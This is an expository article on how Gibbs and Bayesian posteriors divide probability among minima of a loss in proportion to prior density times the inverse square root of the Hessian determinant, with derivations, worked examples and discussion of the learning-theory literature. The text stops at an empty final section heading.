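# Weighting the minima of a loss by the Hessian determinant in Bayesian and Gibbs learning

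## Gibbs posteriors, minima and curvature

In statistical learning, a Gibbs posterior is a probability distribution over a model's possible settings that favours those that fit the training data well. The Bayesian posterior is a special case. Often several quite different settings fit the data equally well. The Gibbs posterior then divides its probability among them, usually unequally, depending on how quickly the fit worsens away from each one.

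### Loss, prior and inverse temperature

A model has adjustable numbers, called parameters, which form a list w. The list has one entry for a model of a bent coin and billions for a large neural network. Each training example produces an error that depends on w. The loss L(w), also called the empirical risk, is the average of that error over the n training examples. Users care about the population risk, which is the expected error on fresh data, but the learner can compute only L.

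The prior is a probability density over w that the learner adopts before seeing any data, often a Gaussian centred at zero. The Gibbs posterior multiplies the prior by a factor that falls exponentially with the loss:

p(w) = prior(w) · exp(−β L(w)) / Z(β)

Here β is the inverse temperature, which is nonnegative. The partition function Z(β) is the integral of the numerator over all w, and dividing by it makes the total probability one. Maurer, Mirzaei and Pontil (2025) use the same definitions in *Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime*. The terms come from statistical physics, where a body at temperature T occupies a state of energy E with probability proportional to exp(−E/T) in suitable units. The loss corresponds to E and β to 1/T. Usage varies, and the "temperature parameter" in *Practical calibration of the temperature parameter in Gibbs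 posteriors* (2020) is β itself.

At β = 0 the Gibbs posterior is the prior, so the training examples have no influence on it. *Information-theoretic Characterizations of Generalization Error for the Gibbs Algorithm* (2022) concludes that the gap between population risk and training loss is therefore zero on average, though the loss itself may be large. Raising β lowers the average loss. Maurer and colleagues prove this by showing that the derivative of the average loss with respect to β equals minus the variance of the loss under the Gibbs posterior, and a variance is never negative.

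Many other functions also decrease with the loss, so why the exponential? One answer is that among all distributions ρ over w, the Gibbs posterior is the one that minimises

(average of L under ρ) + KL(ρ, prior) / β

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far ρ has moved from the prior. *Gibbs posterior for variable selection in high-dimensional classification and data mining* (2008) describes the second term as a penalty against the "change in knowledge". A large β makes that change cheap, and the fit to the data then dominates.

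### The Bayesian posterior as a special case

Suppose the model assigns a probability to each possible observation, and the error on an example is the log-loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. The likelihood is the product of the probabilities of all n observations, so it equals exp(−nL(w)), where nL(w) is the sum of the errors. With β = n, the Gibbs posterior is therefore the prior times the likelihood, divided by the integral of that product, which is the posterior given by Bayes' theorem.

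*User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) gives this derivation. *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference* (2016) reaches the same result starting from a guarantee on the error on fresh data. With log-loss, the distribution over w that makes this guarantee tightest is the Bayesian posterior.

For example, someone draws n tickets with replacement from an urn of white and black tickets, where the proportion w of white tickets is unknown, and gets x white ones. The likelihood is w^x (1 − w)^(n − x), and the loss is lowest at w = x/n. With a flat prior and 50 white tickets in 100 draws, the posterior peaks at 0.5 and has a standard deviation of about 0.05. With 5,000 white tickets in 10,000 draws, the standard deviation is about 0.005. More data under log-loss therefore acts like a lower temperature, except that new data also change L.

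β need not equal n. Some statisticians choose a smaller value, which gives a "tempered" posterior. The *User-friendly introduction* cites a proof by Peter Grünwald that a sufficiently tempered posterior converges to the right answer in some settings where the Bayesian posterior does not.

### Where the probability goes as β grows

If two parameter settings have equal prior density and their losses differ by 0.01, the one with the lower loss has exp(0.01β) times the posterior density of the other. This factor is 2.7 at β = 100 and about 22,000 at β = 1,000.

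That alone does not determine where the probability lies, because bad settings may vastly outnumber good ones. *Laplace Approximation* (2024), a set of teaching notes, raises this worry about integrals of this kind. But the volume of bad settings stays fixed while the exponential penalty on them keeps growing. *Under what conditions do Gibbs measures concentrate on the minimizers*, an explanatory note on a 1980 paper by the mathematician Chii-Ruey Hwang, argues roughly as follows. We subtract a constant so that the lowest loss is zero, and pick any threshold a > 0.

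- Settings with loss above a contribute at most exp(−βa) to the partition function.
- Settings with loss below a/2 contribute at least m · exp(−βa/2), where m is the prior probability of that region.
- The posterior probability of a loss above a is therefore at most exp(−βa/2) / m.

Since m is positive and does not depend on β, the bound goes to zero as β → ∞. This holds for every a, however small, so the probability concentrates on the global minima in the limit.

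Getting close to the limit can require a very large β. Maurer (2025), in *Generalization of the Gibbs algorithm with high probability at low temperatures*, estimates orders of magnitude for a problem like MNIST, the handwritten digit dataset, with 10,000 training examples and a test error of 1%. The prior probability of a loss below 0.001 is about e^(−100), or 4 × 10^(−44). With this value for m and a = 0.002, the bound above is vacuous until β exceeds 100,000.

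The argument also does not distinguish between global minima. If two separate points w₁ and w₂ both attain the lowest loss, the factor exp(−βL) is the same at both, however large β is, and cancels from any comparison between them. The loss in the neighbourhood of each point, together with the prior there, can still favour one over the other.

### Curvature and the volume of low loss

With one parameter, the picture is a curve with a valley. At the bottom the slope is zero, so close by the loss behaves like a parabola:

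L(w) ≈ L(w₁) + ½ h (w − w₁)²

The curvature h is the second derivative of the loss at w₁. The loss stays within ε of its minimum as long as w is within √(2ε/h) of w₁, so a valley with curvature 100 is a tenth as wide as one with curvature 1. In the urn example, the curvature at x/n = p is 1/(p(1 − p)), which is 4 when half the tickets are white and about 11 when a tenth are. The same number of draws therefore gives a more precise estimate of a colour's share when that colour is rare.

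With two parameters the valley becomes a bowl, and one number no longer describes its curvature. The bowl has a curvature along each parameter axis, plus a cross term for how the slope along one axis changes with movement along the other. The Hessian H is the square table of these second derivatives. A horizontal slice through the bowl at height ε above the bottom is an ellipse, with its short axis in the direction of greatest curvature and its long axis in the direction of least. These directions are the eigenvectors of H, and the curvatures along them are its eigenvalues, λ₁ and λ₂. The one-dimensional rule gives half-axes of √(2ε/λ₁) and √(2ε/λ₂), so the ellipse has area 2πε/√(λ₁λ₂).

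The product of the eigenvalues is the determinant of H, det(H). For a two-by-two table it is also the product of the diagonal entries minus the product of the other two. Four small cases show which features of the bowl affect it:

| Hessian, row by row | Eigenvalues | Determinant | Area of the low-loss ellipse |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0), (0, 4) | 4 and 4 | 16 | 1.57 ε |
| (16, 0), (0, 1) | 16 and 1 | 16 | 1.57 ε |
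| (5, 3), (3, 5) | 8 and 2 | 16 | 1.57 ε |
| (5, 0), (0, 5) | 5 and 5 | 25 | 1.26 ε |

The first three bowls have the same area of low loss, even though the steepest curvature in the second is four times that in the first. People often call minima "sharp" or "flat" based on the steepest direction, but the determinant can rank them quite differently. The last two rows have the same diagonal entries but different determinants, so the area cannot be found from curvature along the parameter axes alone.

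With d parameters the ellipse becomes an ellipsoid of volume

c · (2ε)^(d/2) · det(H)^(−1/2)

where c, the volume of a ball of radius one, depends only on d. Two minima of the same model share every factor except the last. The ratio of their low-loss volumes is therefore the ratio of their values of det(H)^(−1/2), whatever the height ε, provided the parabolic approximation holds. In high dimension small differences compound: if a model has 1,000 parameters and every curvature at one minimum is 10% higher than at another, its low-loss volume is smaller by a factor of about 5 × 10^20.

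The formula breaks down when an eigenvalue of the Hessian is zero. The loss is then flat in some direction, at least to second order, so the determinant is zero and the formula gives an infinite volume. *Convergence rates of Gibbs measures with degenerate minimum* (2021) studies minima of this kind, called degenerate, for which the usual Gaussian integral diverges. Volume can still be defined without the Hessian. Maurer measures the width of a minimum by the prior probability of the connected region of low loss around it.

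When several isolated minima have equal depth and their Hessians have only positive eigenvalues, each minimum's share of the posterior probability approaches a value proportional to prior(w) · det(H)^(−1/2), the determinant weight, as β grows. Real training may not reproduce these shares. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual way to train a neural network, takes noisy downhill steps and was not designed to sample from a Gibbs posterior. A variant called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) adds Gaussian noise to sample from it approximately.

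### From Laplace's urn to learning theory

The urn is Pierre-Simon Laplace's own example, from a memoir of 1774. *Computing Bayes* (2022), a history of Bayesian computation, reconstructs his argument. Laplace wanted to show that, as the draws accumulate, the probability that the true proportion of white tickets lies within any given distance of x/n tends to one. He needed the integral of w^x (1 − w)^(n − x) between two limits, which Thomas Bayes had got stuck on before him. Laplace saw that for large n nearly all of the integral comes from near the peak of the integrand. Expanding the logarithm of the integrand to second order there gives a Gaussian whose variance is the reciprocal of n times the curvature.

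Stigler (1986), in *Laplace's 1774 Memoir on Inverse Probability*, judges the memoir arguably the most influential article on mathematical statistics published before 1800. The question of how posterior mass is divided among several peaks could not arise in the memoir, because its urn problem has one parameter and a likelihood with a single peak.

This weighting of minima comes up in *Laplace's Method Revisited* (Hwang, 1980), which treats Laplace's method as a statement about probability distributions. Under suitable conditions, the Gibbs distributions converge to a definite distribution on the set of minima. The problem seems to have grown out of physics-inspired models of patterns. Hwang's follow-up paper, *A generalization of Laplace's method*, cites Hwang's 1978 thesis at Brown University, "Frozen patterns and minimal energy states", and lectures on pattern theory by Ulf Grenander.

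*Gibbs posterior convergence and the thermodynamic formalism* (2019) credits Stuart and Donald Geman with bringing the inverse temperature β into Bayesian models. In a 1984 paper on restoring degraded images, they raised β slowly enough to guarantee reaching the peak of the posterior. They wanted to find the best setting, so how probability was divided among tied settings did not matter much. Statisticians were slow to adopt the Gibbs posterior for general losses, and the 2008 paper on variable selection says most of them had overlooked it.

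To bound the excess risk of a learner that draws its parameters from a Gibbs posterior, Kuzborskij, Cesa-Bianchi and Szepesvári (2019), in *Distribution-Dependent Analysis of Gibbs-ERM Principle*, needed to know which minimum the learner would land in. Excess risk here is the learner's population risk (its expected loss on fresh data) minus that of a reference minimum. They worked with the population risk plus a penalty on large parameters, and assumed isolated minima. In the limit, every minimum above the lowest level has probability zero, and each global minimum has a share inversely proportional to the square root of its Hessian determinant. Their description can be confusing because they say the share is proportional to the "reciprocal" of an ellipsoid's volume, then add that minima with larger volume are more probable. The second statement is correct if "volume" refers to the ellipsoid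 of low loss, which grows as the determinant shrinks.

The same formula appears in *Finite-Nudge Equilibrium Propagation in Thermal Ensembles* (2025), which studies a way to train networks that behave like physical systems at a temperature. In that paper, the minima are states of the network, with its parameters held fixed. As the temperature falls to zero, flatter states get larger shares of the probability, and tied states become equally probable only if their Hessian determinants are equal.

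## Calculating the weight of each isolated minimum

The posterior probability near a minimum is the integral of prior(w) · exp(−β L(w)) over a small region around it, divided by Z(β). For most losses this integral cannot be computed exactly, but a Gaussian integral approximates it closely when β is large. The only quantities this approximation requires from each minimum are the prior density, the loss and the determinant of the Hessian.

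### From the integral to the formula

Suppose the loss has k minima, w₁ to w_k, with equal or nearly equal losses L₁ to L_k, and is clearly higher away from them. Suppose also that each minimum is nondegenerate, so its Hessian H_i has d positive eigenvalues, where d is the number of parameters.

We first draw small, non-overlapping regions around the minima and split Z(β) into k integrals over these regions plus one over everything else. Such regions exist because nondegenerate minima are isolated. *Asymptotic Analysis of Gaussian Integrals. I. Isolated Minimum Points* (Ellis and Rosen, 1982) proves this even for infinite-dimensional spaces. The concentration argument from the previous section applies to the remaining region, so its integral becomes negligible as β grows.

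Next, expand the loss to second order inside each region. The slope at a minimum is zero, so there is no first-order term:

L(w) ≈ L_i + ½ (w − w_i)ᵀ H_i (w − w_i)

The last term equals ½(λ₁u₁² + … + λ_d u_d²), where u₁ to u_d are the distances moved along the eigenvectors of H_i and λ₁ to λ_d are the corresponding eigenvalues. The prior barely changes across a small region, so we can use its value at w_i throughout.

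Now the integral is easy, because the exponential of a sum is a product. The d-dimensional integral breaks into d separate ones, each of the form

∫ exp(−½ β λ_j u²) du = √(2π / (β λ_j))

Strictly, u should stay inside the region, but this formula integrates over the whole line. The difference is negligible for large β, because the Gaussian's standard deviation, 1/√(βλ_j), shrinks while the region stays the same size. *Finite Markov chains coupled to general Markov processes and an application to metastability II* (2021) gives a precise one-dimensional version, due to Laplace. If the loss has a continuous second derivative and a single lowest point with positive curvature, and the prior is continuous there, the ratio of the true integral to the Gaussian integral tends to 1 as β grows.

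Multiplying the d factors together puts the product of the eigenvalues, which is the determinant, under the square root. The integral over region i is therefore approximately

M_i = prior(w_i) · exp(−β L_i) · (2π/β)^(d/2) · det(H_i)^(−1/2)

Finally, normalise. The contributions of the separate minima simply add up, as the entry *Laplace method* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics states for one-dimensional integrals, so Z(β) is approximately M₁ + … + M_k and the posterior probability near w_i is M_i divided by that sum. If the minima are equally deep, exp(−β L_i) is the same for all of them and cancels. What remains is the determinant weight:

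share of w_i = prior(w_i) det(H_i)^(−1/2) / Σ_j prior(w_j) det(H_j)^(−1/2)

Even a small difference in loss can overturn these shares, since β multiplies it.

### Why β cancels

The unnormalised mass M_i around each minimum contains the factor β^(−d/2), so it shrinks as β grows. Quadrupling β halves the width of every Gaussian in every direction, so with d parameters each mass falls by a factor of 2^d. The ratios between the masses stay the same because curvature affects how wide each Gaussian is but not how fast it narrows. De Bortoli and Desolneux (2022) state the same scaling for a single minimum with an invertible Hessian, where the integral is proportional to the temperature raised to the power d/2.

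The cancellation fails if some minimum narrows at a different rate, which can happen at a boundary. A parameter that must not be negative, such as a variance, may have its lowest loss at zero, with the loss already sloping upwards there. The exponent then falls linearly with distance, and a second formula in *Finite Markov chains coupled to general Markov processes and an application to metastability II* gives the integral as prior · exp(−βL) / (β · slope). It falls as 1/β rather than 1/√β. With a flat prior and β = 10,000, the integral is 0.0001 times the common factor prior · exp(−βL) for a boundary minimum of slope 1, and about 0.025 times that factor for an equally deep interior minimum of curvature 1. The interior minimum therefore has about 250 times the mass, and the ratio keeps growing with β. Degenerate minima also break the cancellation, but they gain mass relative to nondegenerate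 ones as β grows, because they narrow more slowly.

### Worked examples

Take one parameter, a flat prior and two equally deep minima with curvatures 1 and 100. Their values of det(H)^(−1/2) are 1/√1 = 1 and 1/√100 = 0.1, so the shares are

1 / (1 + 0.1) = 10/11 and 0.1 / (1 + 0.1) = 1/11

or about 91% and 9%. *Limit Theorems for Stationary Distributions of Birth-and-Death Processes* arrives at the same rule for a quite different system, a random process that moves up or down one step at a time. There too, each minimum of the potential has a limiting probability proportional to one over the square root of its second derivative.

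The tenfold difference comes entirely from the widths of the two valleys. A prior would cancel it only if it were ten times denser at the sharper minimum than at the flatter one.

The calculation is the same with two parameters. Suppose three equally deep minima have Hessians from the earlier table: (4, 0; 0, 4), (5, 3; 3, 5) and (5, 0; 0, 5), with determinants 16, 16 and 25. Under a flat prior their weights are in the ratio 1/4 : 1/4 : 1/5, which gives shares of 5/14, 5/14 and 4/14.

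In high dimension it is better to work with logarithms. For two minima with equal loss and prior density,

log(odds of w₁ against w₂) = ½ [log det(H₂) − log det(H₁)]

and each log-determinant is the sum of the logarithms of the eigenvalues. Suppose there are 1,000 parameters and every curvature at w₂ is 1% higher than the corresponding one at w₁. Each direction adds ½ log(1.01), or about 0.005, to the log odds. A thousand of them add up to 4.98, and the odds are exp(4.98), about 145 to 1. The first minimum gets 99.3% of the probability even though no single direction would reveal much difference between the two. With a million parameters and the same 1% difference, the odds would be a number with more than 2,000 digits.

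These odds are so lopsided because all the curvatures differ in the same direction. If each curvature at w₂ were instead 1% higher or lower at random, the contributions would mostly cancel. For 1,000 parameters, the log odds would typically be about 0.16 in either direction, or odds of about 1.2 to 1. Consistent measurement errors also add up, so overestimating every curvature at one minimum by 1% makes the odds wrong by a factor of 145.

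### Hwang's theorem for finitely many minima

The derivation above is approximate at any particular β, but Hwang showed that the result is exact in the limit as β → ∞. If there are finitely many global minima and all are nondegenerate, the Gibbs distributions converge to a distribution that puts all its probability on those minima, with each minimum's probability given by its determinant weight.

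The posterior converges weakly, which means that the posterior average of any bounded continuous function of w approaches the weighted average of the function's values at the minima. A model's predicted probability for a label is often such a function. If the model predicts 0.9 at the minimum with share 10/11 and 0.2 at the minimum with share 1/11, the posterior prediction tends to 9.2/11, or about 0.84.

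Hasenpflug, Rudolf and Sprungk (2022), in *Wasserstein convergence rates of increasingly concentrating probability measures*, write out the weights with the prior included, exactly as above. Their conditions are close to Hwang's, and for isolated minima they amount to the following:

- The prior density is positive and smooth.
- The integrals that define the distribution and its moments are finite.
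- The loss has enough continuous derivatives near each minimum, and the Hessian there is positive definite, meaning that all its eigenvalues are positive.
- Outside any fixed neighbourhoods of the minima, the loss stays above its lowest value by some positive amount.

The last condition rules out losses with an infinite sequence of other local minima whose values approach the global minimum. With such a loss, probability could shift from the global minima to those local minima, even if the Hessians at the global minima were calculated correctly.

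An example illustrates that, as β goes to infinity, the loss's shape affects the weights only through the second derivative at each minimum. The loss has one parameter and equals x² exp(x) between −1 and 1, and (x − 2)² elsewhere. Its minima are at 0 and 2. The loss is lopsided around 0 and an exact parabola around 2, but the second derivative is 2 at both minima, so with a flat prior each gets exactly half the weight in the limit. At finite β the lopsidedness has a small effect, and the minimum at 0 gets about 50.1% of the weight when β = 100.

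Rescaling the weights around a minimum shows why the effect of the loss's higher-order terms fades as β grows. The posterior there has a width of order 1/√β, so we write w = w_i + h/√β with h fixed. In the exponent, β times the quadratic term of the loss becomes ½ hᵀH_i h, which doesn't depend on β. The cubic term scales as β · (h/√β)³ = h³/√β, which vanishes as β grows, and terms of higher order vanish faster.

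### The Gaussian mixture around the minima

Hwang's limit gives the share of each minimum but collapses everything near it into a point. In "Gibbs measures asymptotics" (2010), K. B. Athreya and Hwang instead magnified the region around each minimum. *Convergence rates of Gibbs measures with degenerate minimum* restates their theorems for a flat prior. The theorems assume that β(L − L_i) converges to some function g_i(h) after suitable magnification. They also assume a technical condition that allows the limit and the integral to be exchanged. The weight of minimum i is then the integral of exp(−g_i(h)) over all h.

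For a nondegenerate minimum, g_i(h) = ½ hᵀH_i h, and the integral of e^(−g_i) is (2π)^(d/2) det(H_i)^(−1/2). The first factor is the same for all the minima, so it cancels when the weights are normalized, which gives the determinant weights again. The theorem also gives each direction an exponent that describes how fast the posterior narrows along it. Only the minima with the smallest sum of exponents keep any probability in the limit. At a nondegenerate minimum every exponent is ½, so the sum is d/2. If all the minima are nondegenerate, their sums are therefore equal and they all keep some probability.

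Athreya and Hwang's single-minimum theorem also describes the posterior's shape: the magnified distribution converges to one with density proportional to exp(−g(h)), which is a Gaussian when the minimum is nondegenerate. *Convergence rates of Gibbs measures with degenerate minimum* extends this to several minima by looking at the posterior inside a small ball around each one. Putting the shares and the shapes together gives a usable description of the posterior at large but finite β:

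p(w) ≈ Σ_i share_i · N(w_i, (β H_i)⁻¹)

where N(w_i, (β H_i)⁻¹) is a Gaussian centred at w_i with covariance matrix (β H_i)⁻¹. To draw a sample from this mixture, first choose a minimum according to the shares, then add Gaussian noise that is wide in the flat directions and narrow in the steep ones.

Egéa, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-modal Laplace based sampling*, use such a mixture to sample from posteriors with several peaks. They centre each Gaussian at a peak of the posterior density rather than at a minimum of the loss, and add the prior's curvature, divided by β, to the Hessian. If the prior is fixed, both adjustments disappear as β grows. They then correct the mixture by importance sampling, which weights each draw by the ratio of the true posterior density to the mixture density. If the mixture matched the posterior poorly, a few draws would have nearly all the weight. Egéa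 and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the effective number of draws approaches the actual number as β grows, so the correction becomes negligible.

### The distribution over minima in learning theory

Lemma 5 of Kuzborskij and colleagues has the determinant weights as its limit, and it also bounds each minimum's share at finite β. The function in the exponent is their penalised population risk, R(w) + λ‖w‖², where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared parameters. Practitioners call the penalty λ‖w‖² weight decay. (Here λ without a subscript is the strength of the penalty, while λ₁ to λ_d are still eigenvalues.)

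The lemma assumes that every local minimum of the penalised risk is nondegenerate. To support this assumption, Kuzborskij and colleagues cite a theorem about ReLU networks trained with weight decay, but that theorem concerns sufficiently low minima of the training loss. They only suspect that it carries over to the population risk.

#### What weight decay does to the Hessian

The penalty has second derivative 2λ in every direction, so the Hessian of the penalised risk is H + 2λI, where I is the identity matrix. Every eigenvalue rises by 2λ, including any that were zero, which makes the weights more equal. For example, if two minima have curvatures 1 and 100 and 2λ = 1, the penalised curvatures are 2 and 101, and the odds in favour of the flatter minimum fall from 10 to 1 to about 7 to 1. The penalty also moves the minima and changes their depths, so this comparison requires the two to be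 equally deep after the penalty is added.

Translated to this setting, Ellis and Rosen's version of the determinant is det(I + H/(2λ)), which equals det(H + 2λI) divided by (2λ)^d. The divisor is the same at every minimum, so the weights do not change. In this form, each eigenvalue λ_j contributes a factor of 1 + λ_j/(2λ), which is close to one when λ_j is much smaller than 2λ. Nearly flat directions therefore have almost no influence on the weights.

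Weight decay in the exponent differs from a fixed Gaussian prior because the factor exp(−βλ‖w‖²) narrows as β grows, whereas a fixed prior keeps its width and affects the limit only through its density at each minimum. Kuzborskij and colleagues conflate the two when they describe their Gibbs density as the distribution that minimises the average loss plus 1/β times its KL divergence from a Gaussian of variance 1/λ. That distribution is proportional to exp(−βL(w) − λ‖w‖²/2). Its penalty on ‖w‖² does not grow with β, so its limiting weights would contain det(H) rather than det(H + 2λI).

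#### The bound at finite temperature

Around each minimum w_i, Kuzborskij and colleagues draw an ellipsoid whose axes follow the curvature, consisting of the points w with (w − w_i)ᵀ(H_i + 2λI)(w − w_i) ≤ r². They assume that the Hessian changes at a limited rate, so inside the ellipsoid the penalised risk differs from its quadratic expansion by at most ε_i(r)/6, where ε_i(r) grows like r³. The mass of the ellipsoid is therefore within a factor of exp(β ε_i(r)/6) of a Gaussian integral over the same ellipsoid.

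That integral is the full Gaussian integral times the fraction of the Gaussian that lies inside the ellipsoid. Because each ellipsoid follows the curvature of its own minimum, this fraction depends only on d and βr². It is therefore the same for sharp and flat minima and cancels when their weights are compared. Round balls of equal radius would contain a larger fraction of the Gaussian at a sharp minimum than at a flat one.

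The share of minimum i, as a fraction of the total mass in all the ellipsoids, is then at most

exp(β ε/3) / Σ_j exp(β(R_i − R_j)) √(D_i / D_j)

where ε is the largest of the ε_i(r), R_i is the penalised risk at minimum i, and D_i is det(H_i + 2λI). The numerator allows for an error of βε/6 in the mass of minimum i and another βε/6 in the total.

As β grows with a suitably shrinking r, the numerator tends to one. If minimum i is not global, at least one term in the denominator goes to infinity, so the share goes to zero. If minimum i is global, only the global minima contribute to the sum, and the bound tends to 1 / Σ_j √(D_i/D_j). For two global minima with penalised curvatures 1 and 100, the limits are 1/(1 + 0.1) = 10/11 and 1/(1 + 10) = 1/11 respectively, as before.

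The published proof establishes only these upper limits, though the lemma states an equality. Equality follows because the shares and their upper limits both add up to one, so no share can be below its limit.

#### How fast the neighbourhoods should shrink

The radius r must shrink fast enough that the quadratic expansion is accurate inside the ellipsoids, which requires βr³ to go to zero. It must also shrink slowly enough that the ellipsoids hold nearly all the probability, which requires βr² to go to infinity. If r = β^(−p), both conditions hold when p is strictly between 1/3 and 1/2.

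Lemma 5 assumes only that p > 0. Its proof shows that ε goes to zero, but the bound contains βε, which goes to zero only if p > 1/3. The conclusion is still true for smaller p, because the extra space in a larger ellipsoid contains a negligible share of the mass, but the proof as written does not cover that case. A later remark in the paper gives a range closer to the correct one, though it includes p = 1/3, where βε need not vanish.

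For fixed β and p, the ellipses contain less of the Gaussian mass as the number of parameters grows. If p = 0.4 and β = 1,000,000, then r is about 0.004. Setting ε = r³ for simplicity makes the factor exp(βε/3) about 1.02, so the bound is only about 2% above the determinant weight. With two parameters, the ellipses contain all but 0.04% of the Gaussian mass. With 1,000 parameters, they contain practically none of it, because most of a high-dimensional Gaussian lies far from its centre. For them to contain half, β would have to be about 10^15. At β = 1,000,000, the bound on the relative shares would still hold with 1,000 parameters, but it would cover only a negligible part of the posterior.

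#### Population risk and a single dataset

The distribution in Lemma 5 comes from the population risk, whereas the learner's Gibbs posterior uses the loss on one dataset. The two can divide their probability among the minima very differently.

If two minima have the same population risk, and the difference between their errors on a single example has a standard deviation of 1, their training losses on n = 10,000 examples will typically differ by about 0.01 by chance. In the Bayesian case β = n, so the minimum with the lower training loss gains a factor of about exp(100), or 10^43, in relative weight, and the determinants hardly matter unless their ratio is comparably large. A different dataset could favour the other minimum just as strongly. Minima related by a symmetry of the model remain tied, because their training losses are equal on every dataset.

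At a higher temperature the problem goes away. In one part of their analysis, Kuzborskij and colleagues let β grow only as n^(1/4), which is 10 for the same dataset. The chance difference then contributes a factor of exp(0.1), or about 1.1. Chance differences in loss shrink as 1/√n, so β times the difference goes to zero as n increases. In that limit, the learner's posterior is also split among minima with equal population risk in proportion to their determinant weights.

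## Comparing minima whose losses differ

When minima are not equally deep, the factor exp(−βL_i) in each mass M_i no longer cancels. Dividing the mass around a minimum B by the mass around a minimum A and taking logarithms gives

log odds of B over A = β(L_A − L_B) + ½ ln(det H_A / det H_B) + ln(prior(B) / prior(A))

The first term grows in proportion to β while the other two stay fixed. The deeper minimum therefore always has more weight once β is large enough, but a flatter one can have more weight up to quite large values of β.

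### The crossover temperature

Suppose A has loss 0 and curvature 100, B has loss 0.01 and curvature 1, and the prior is flat. Curvature contributes ½ ln(100) = 2.3 to the log odds of B, and depth contributes −0.01β. (The unit of natural log odds is the nat, so B starts with a lead of 2.3 nats.)

| β | Log odds of B over A, in nats | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 9 to 1 for B |
| 100 | 1.3 | 3.7 to 1 for B |
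| 230 | 0 | even |
| 1,000 | −7.7 | 2,200 to 1 for A |

The crossover is at the β where the depth term cancels the other two:

β = [½ ln(det H_A / det H_B) + ln(prior(B) / prior(A))] / (L_B − L_A)

If the prior were ten times denser at A, B would not lead at any β. If B's loss were 1 rather than 0.01, the formula would give a crossover at β = 2.3, where the posterior is probably too spread out for the Gaussian approximation to be reliable.

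In physics terms, B has higher energy but also higher entropy, and the minimum with the lowest free energy gets the largest share of the posterior probability. With a flat prior, the free energy of a minimum is L_i + ln det(H_i)/(2β), plus a constant common to all minima. Curvature affects the free energy only through the entropy. The average loss near a nondegenerate minimum is about L_i + d/(2β), whatever its Hessian, because the posterior is narrower in the steep directions by just enough to compensate.

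Jastrzębski, Kenton and colleagues (2017), in *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD*, apply this comparison to SGD. They assume that the gradient noise has the same variance σ² in every direction and that training runs long enough to reach equilibrium. Under these assumptions, SGD samples from a Gibbs distribution whose temperature is proportional to the learning rate (the step size) divided by the batch size (the number of examples per step). For this noise, β should be 2 × batch size / (learning rate × σ²). The paper's formula gives a quarter of this value, apparently because of an error in the constant, which doesn't affect the argument.

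With σ = 1, a learning rate of 0.1 and batches of 10, β is 200 and B gets slightly more weight than A. Batches of 100 raise β to 2,000, and A gets almost all the weight. Jastrzębski and colleagues call their assumptions too restrictive to carry over directly to practical training. Luo and Wang (2020), in *How Many Factors Influence Minima in SGD?*, conclude from numerical experiments that the relationships Jastrzębski and colleagues derived may not hold beyond their special case. *SGD as Free Energy Minimization* (2025) hypothesises a looser version of the idea, that SGD at a fixed learning rate minimises a free energy whose temperature rises with the learning rate.

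#### Crossovers in a small network

A landscape with many minima can have several crossovers. Ballard, Das and colleagues (2017), in *Perspective: Energy Landscapes for Machine Learning*, looked for them in a network with three hidden units that predicts the final shape of a three-atom cluster from its starting geometry. They found 162 minima and summed their approximate masses, using the same depth and determinant factors as above. From this sum they calculated an analogue of heat capacity, β² times the variance of the loss. It peaks when probability is moving between minima of different depth, because the loss varies most then.

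The first peak was at a temperature of about 0.2 (β ≈ 5) and came from competition between the two lowest minima. Other peaks appeared at temperatures of about 9 and 20. The peak near 20 involved a minimum with one exceptionally small Hessian eigenvalue, and Ballard and colleagues expect the Gaussian approximation to fail for that minimum.

A peak marks a crossover only roughly, but it does indicate the scale. In the example of A and B, the peak would be at β ≈ 357, where B's share has already fallen to 22%. Ballard and colleagues trained their networks on at least 500 examples, so with β = n the posterior's temperature would be about a hundredth of that at the first peak. At that temperature, the second-lowest minimum would have a negligible share compared with the lowest.

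#### When the determinant term is large

The curvature term was only 2.3 nats in the example because there was one parameter. Zhang, Saxe and colleagues (2018) point out in *Energy-entropy competition and the effectiveness of stochastic gradient descent in machine learning* that the log-determinant is a sum over parameters, so it can grow with the size of the model. They let the number of examples and the number of parameters go to infinity at a fixed ratio, so the depth and curvature terms grow at the same rate. A flatter minimum with higher loss can then dominate the Bayesian posterior even in the limit.

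Suppose a model has a million parameters and every curvature at B is 1% lower than at A. The curvature term is then about 5,025 nats. With β = n = 50,000, B has more weight than A unless its loss is more than 0.1 higher. This assumes that the Gaussian approximation holds in a million dimensions and that no eigenvalue is zero. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the second assumption often fails in networks with more parameters than training examples.

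The conflict between a minimum's depth and its width does seem to occur in neural networks. *Geometry of energy landscapes and the optimizability of deep neural networks* (2018) reports that minima with lower loss tend to be narrower. Adding layers weakens the effect, and in very deep networks the lowest minima are almost as wide as the high ones.

### How close the losses have to be

The determinant weights are accurate only if β times the difference in loss is much smaller than 1. At β = 1,000,000, the difference must be well below one millionth. Whether two minima count as tied therefore depends on how fast the difference shrinks as β grows.

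Egéa and colleagues illustrate this with a loss that has two symmetric minima, at −1 and 1, and add a small tilt that raises the one on the right. In their notation β is n, and the tilted loss is

(x² − 1)² + (1/n)(x + 1)²

The tilt is zero at −1 and about 4/n near 1. The exponent multiplies the tilt by n, which cancels the 1/n and leaves a difference of about 4 however large n is. The limiting weights at −1 and 1 are therefore in the ratio 1 to e^(−4), or about 98.2% to 1.8%. The curvatures are equal in the limit, so they do not affect this ratio. A tilt of size 1/n thus has the same effect as a fixed prior, here one proportional to exp(−(x + 1)²).

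With 1/√n in place of 1/n, the tilt still vanishes as n grows, and the two minima still become equally deep. But the difference in the exponent is now about 4√n, which goes to infinity, so the minimum at −1 has all the weight in the limit. At n = 100, the other minimum's share is already only about 10^(−17). A tie between two minima of the limiting loss is therefore not enough to justify applying the determinant weights.

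For an approximation at finite n, Egéa and colleagues prefer to include all the local minima, even those whose weights vanish as n grows. Each weight in their Gaussian mixture depends on both the loss and the Hessian determinant at the minimum, so these weights shrink gradually.

### Where exact ties occur

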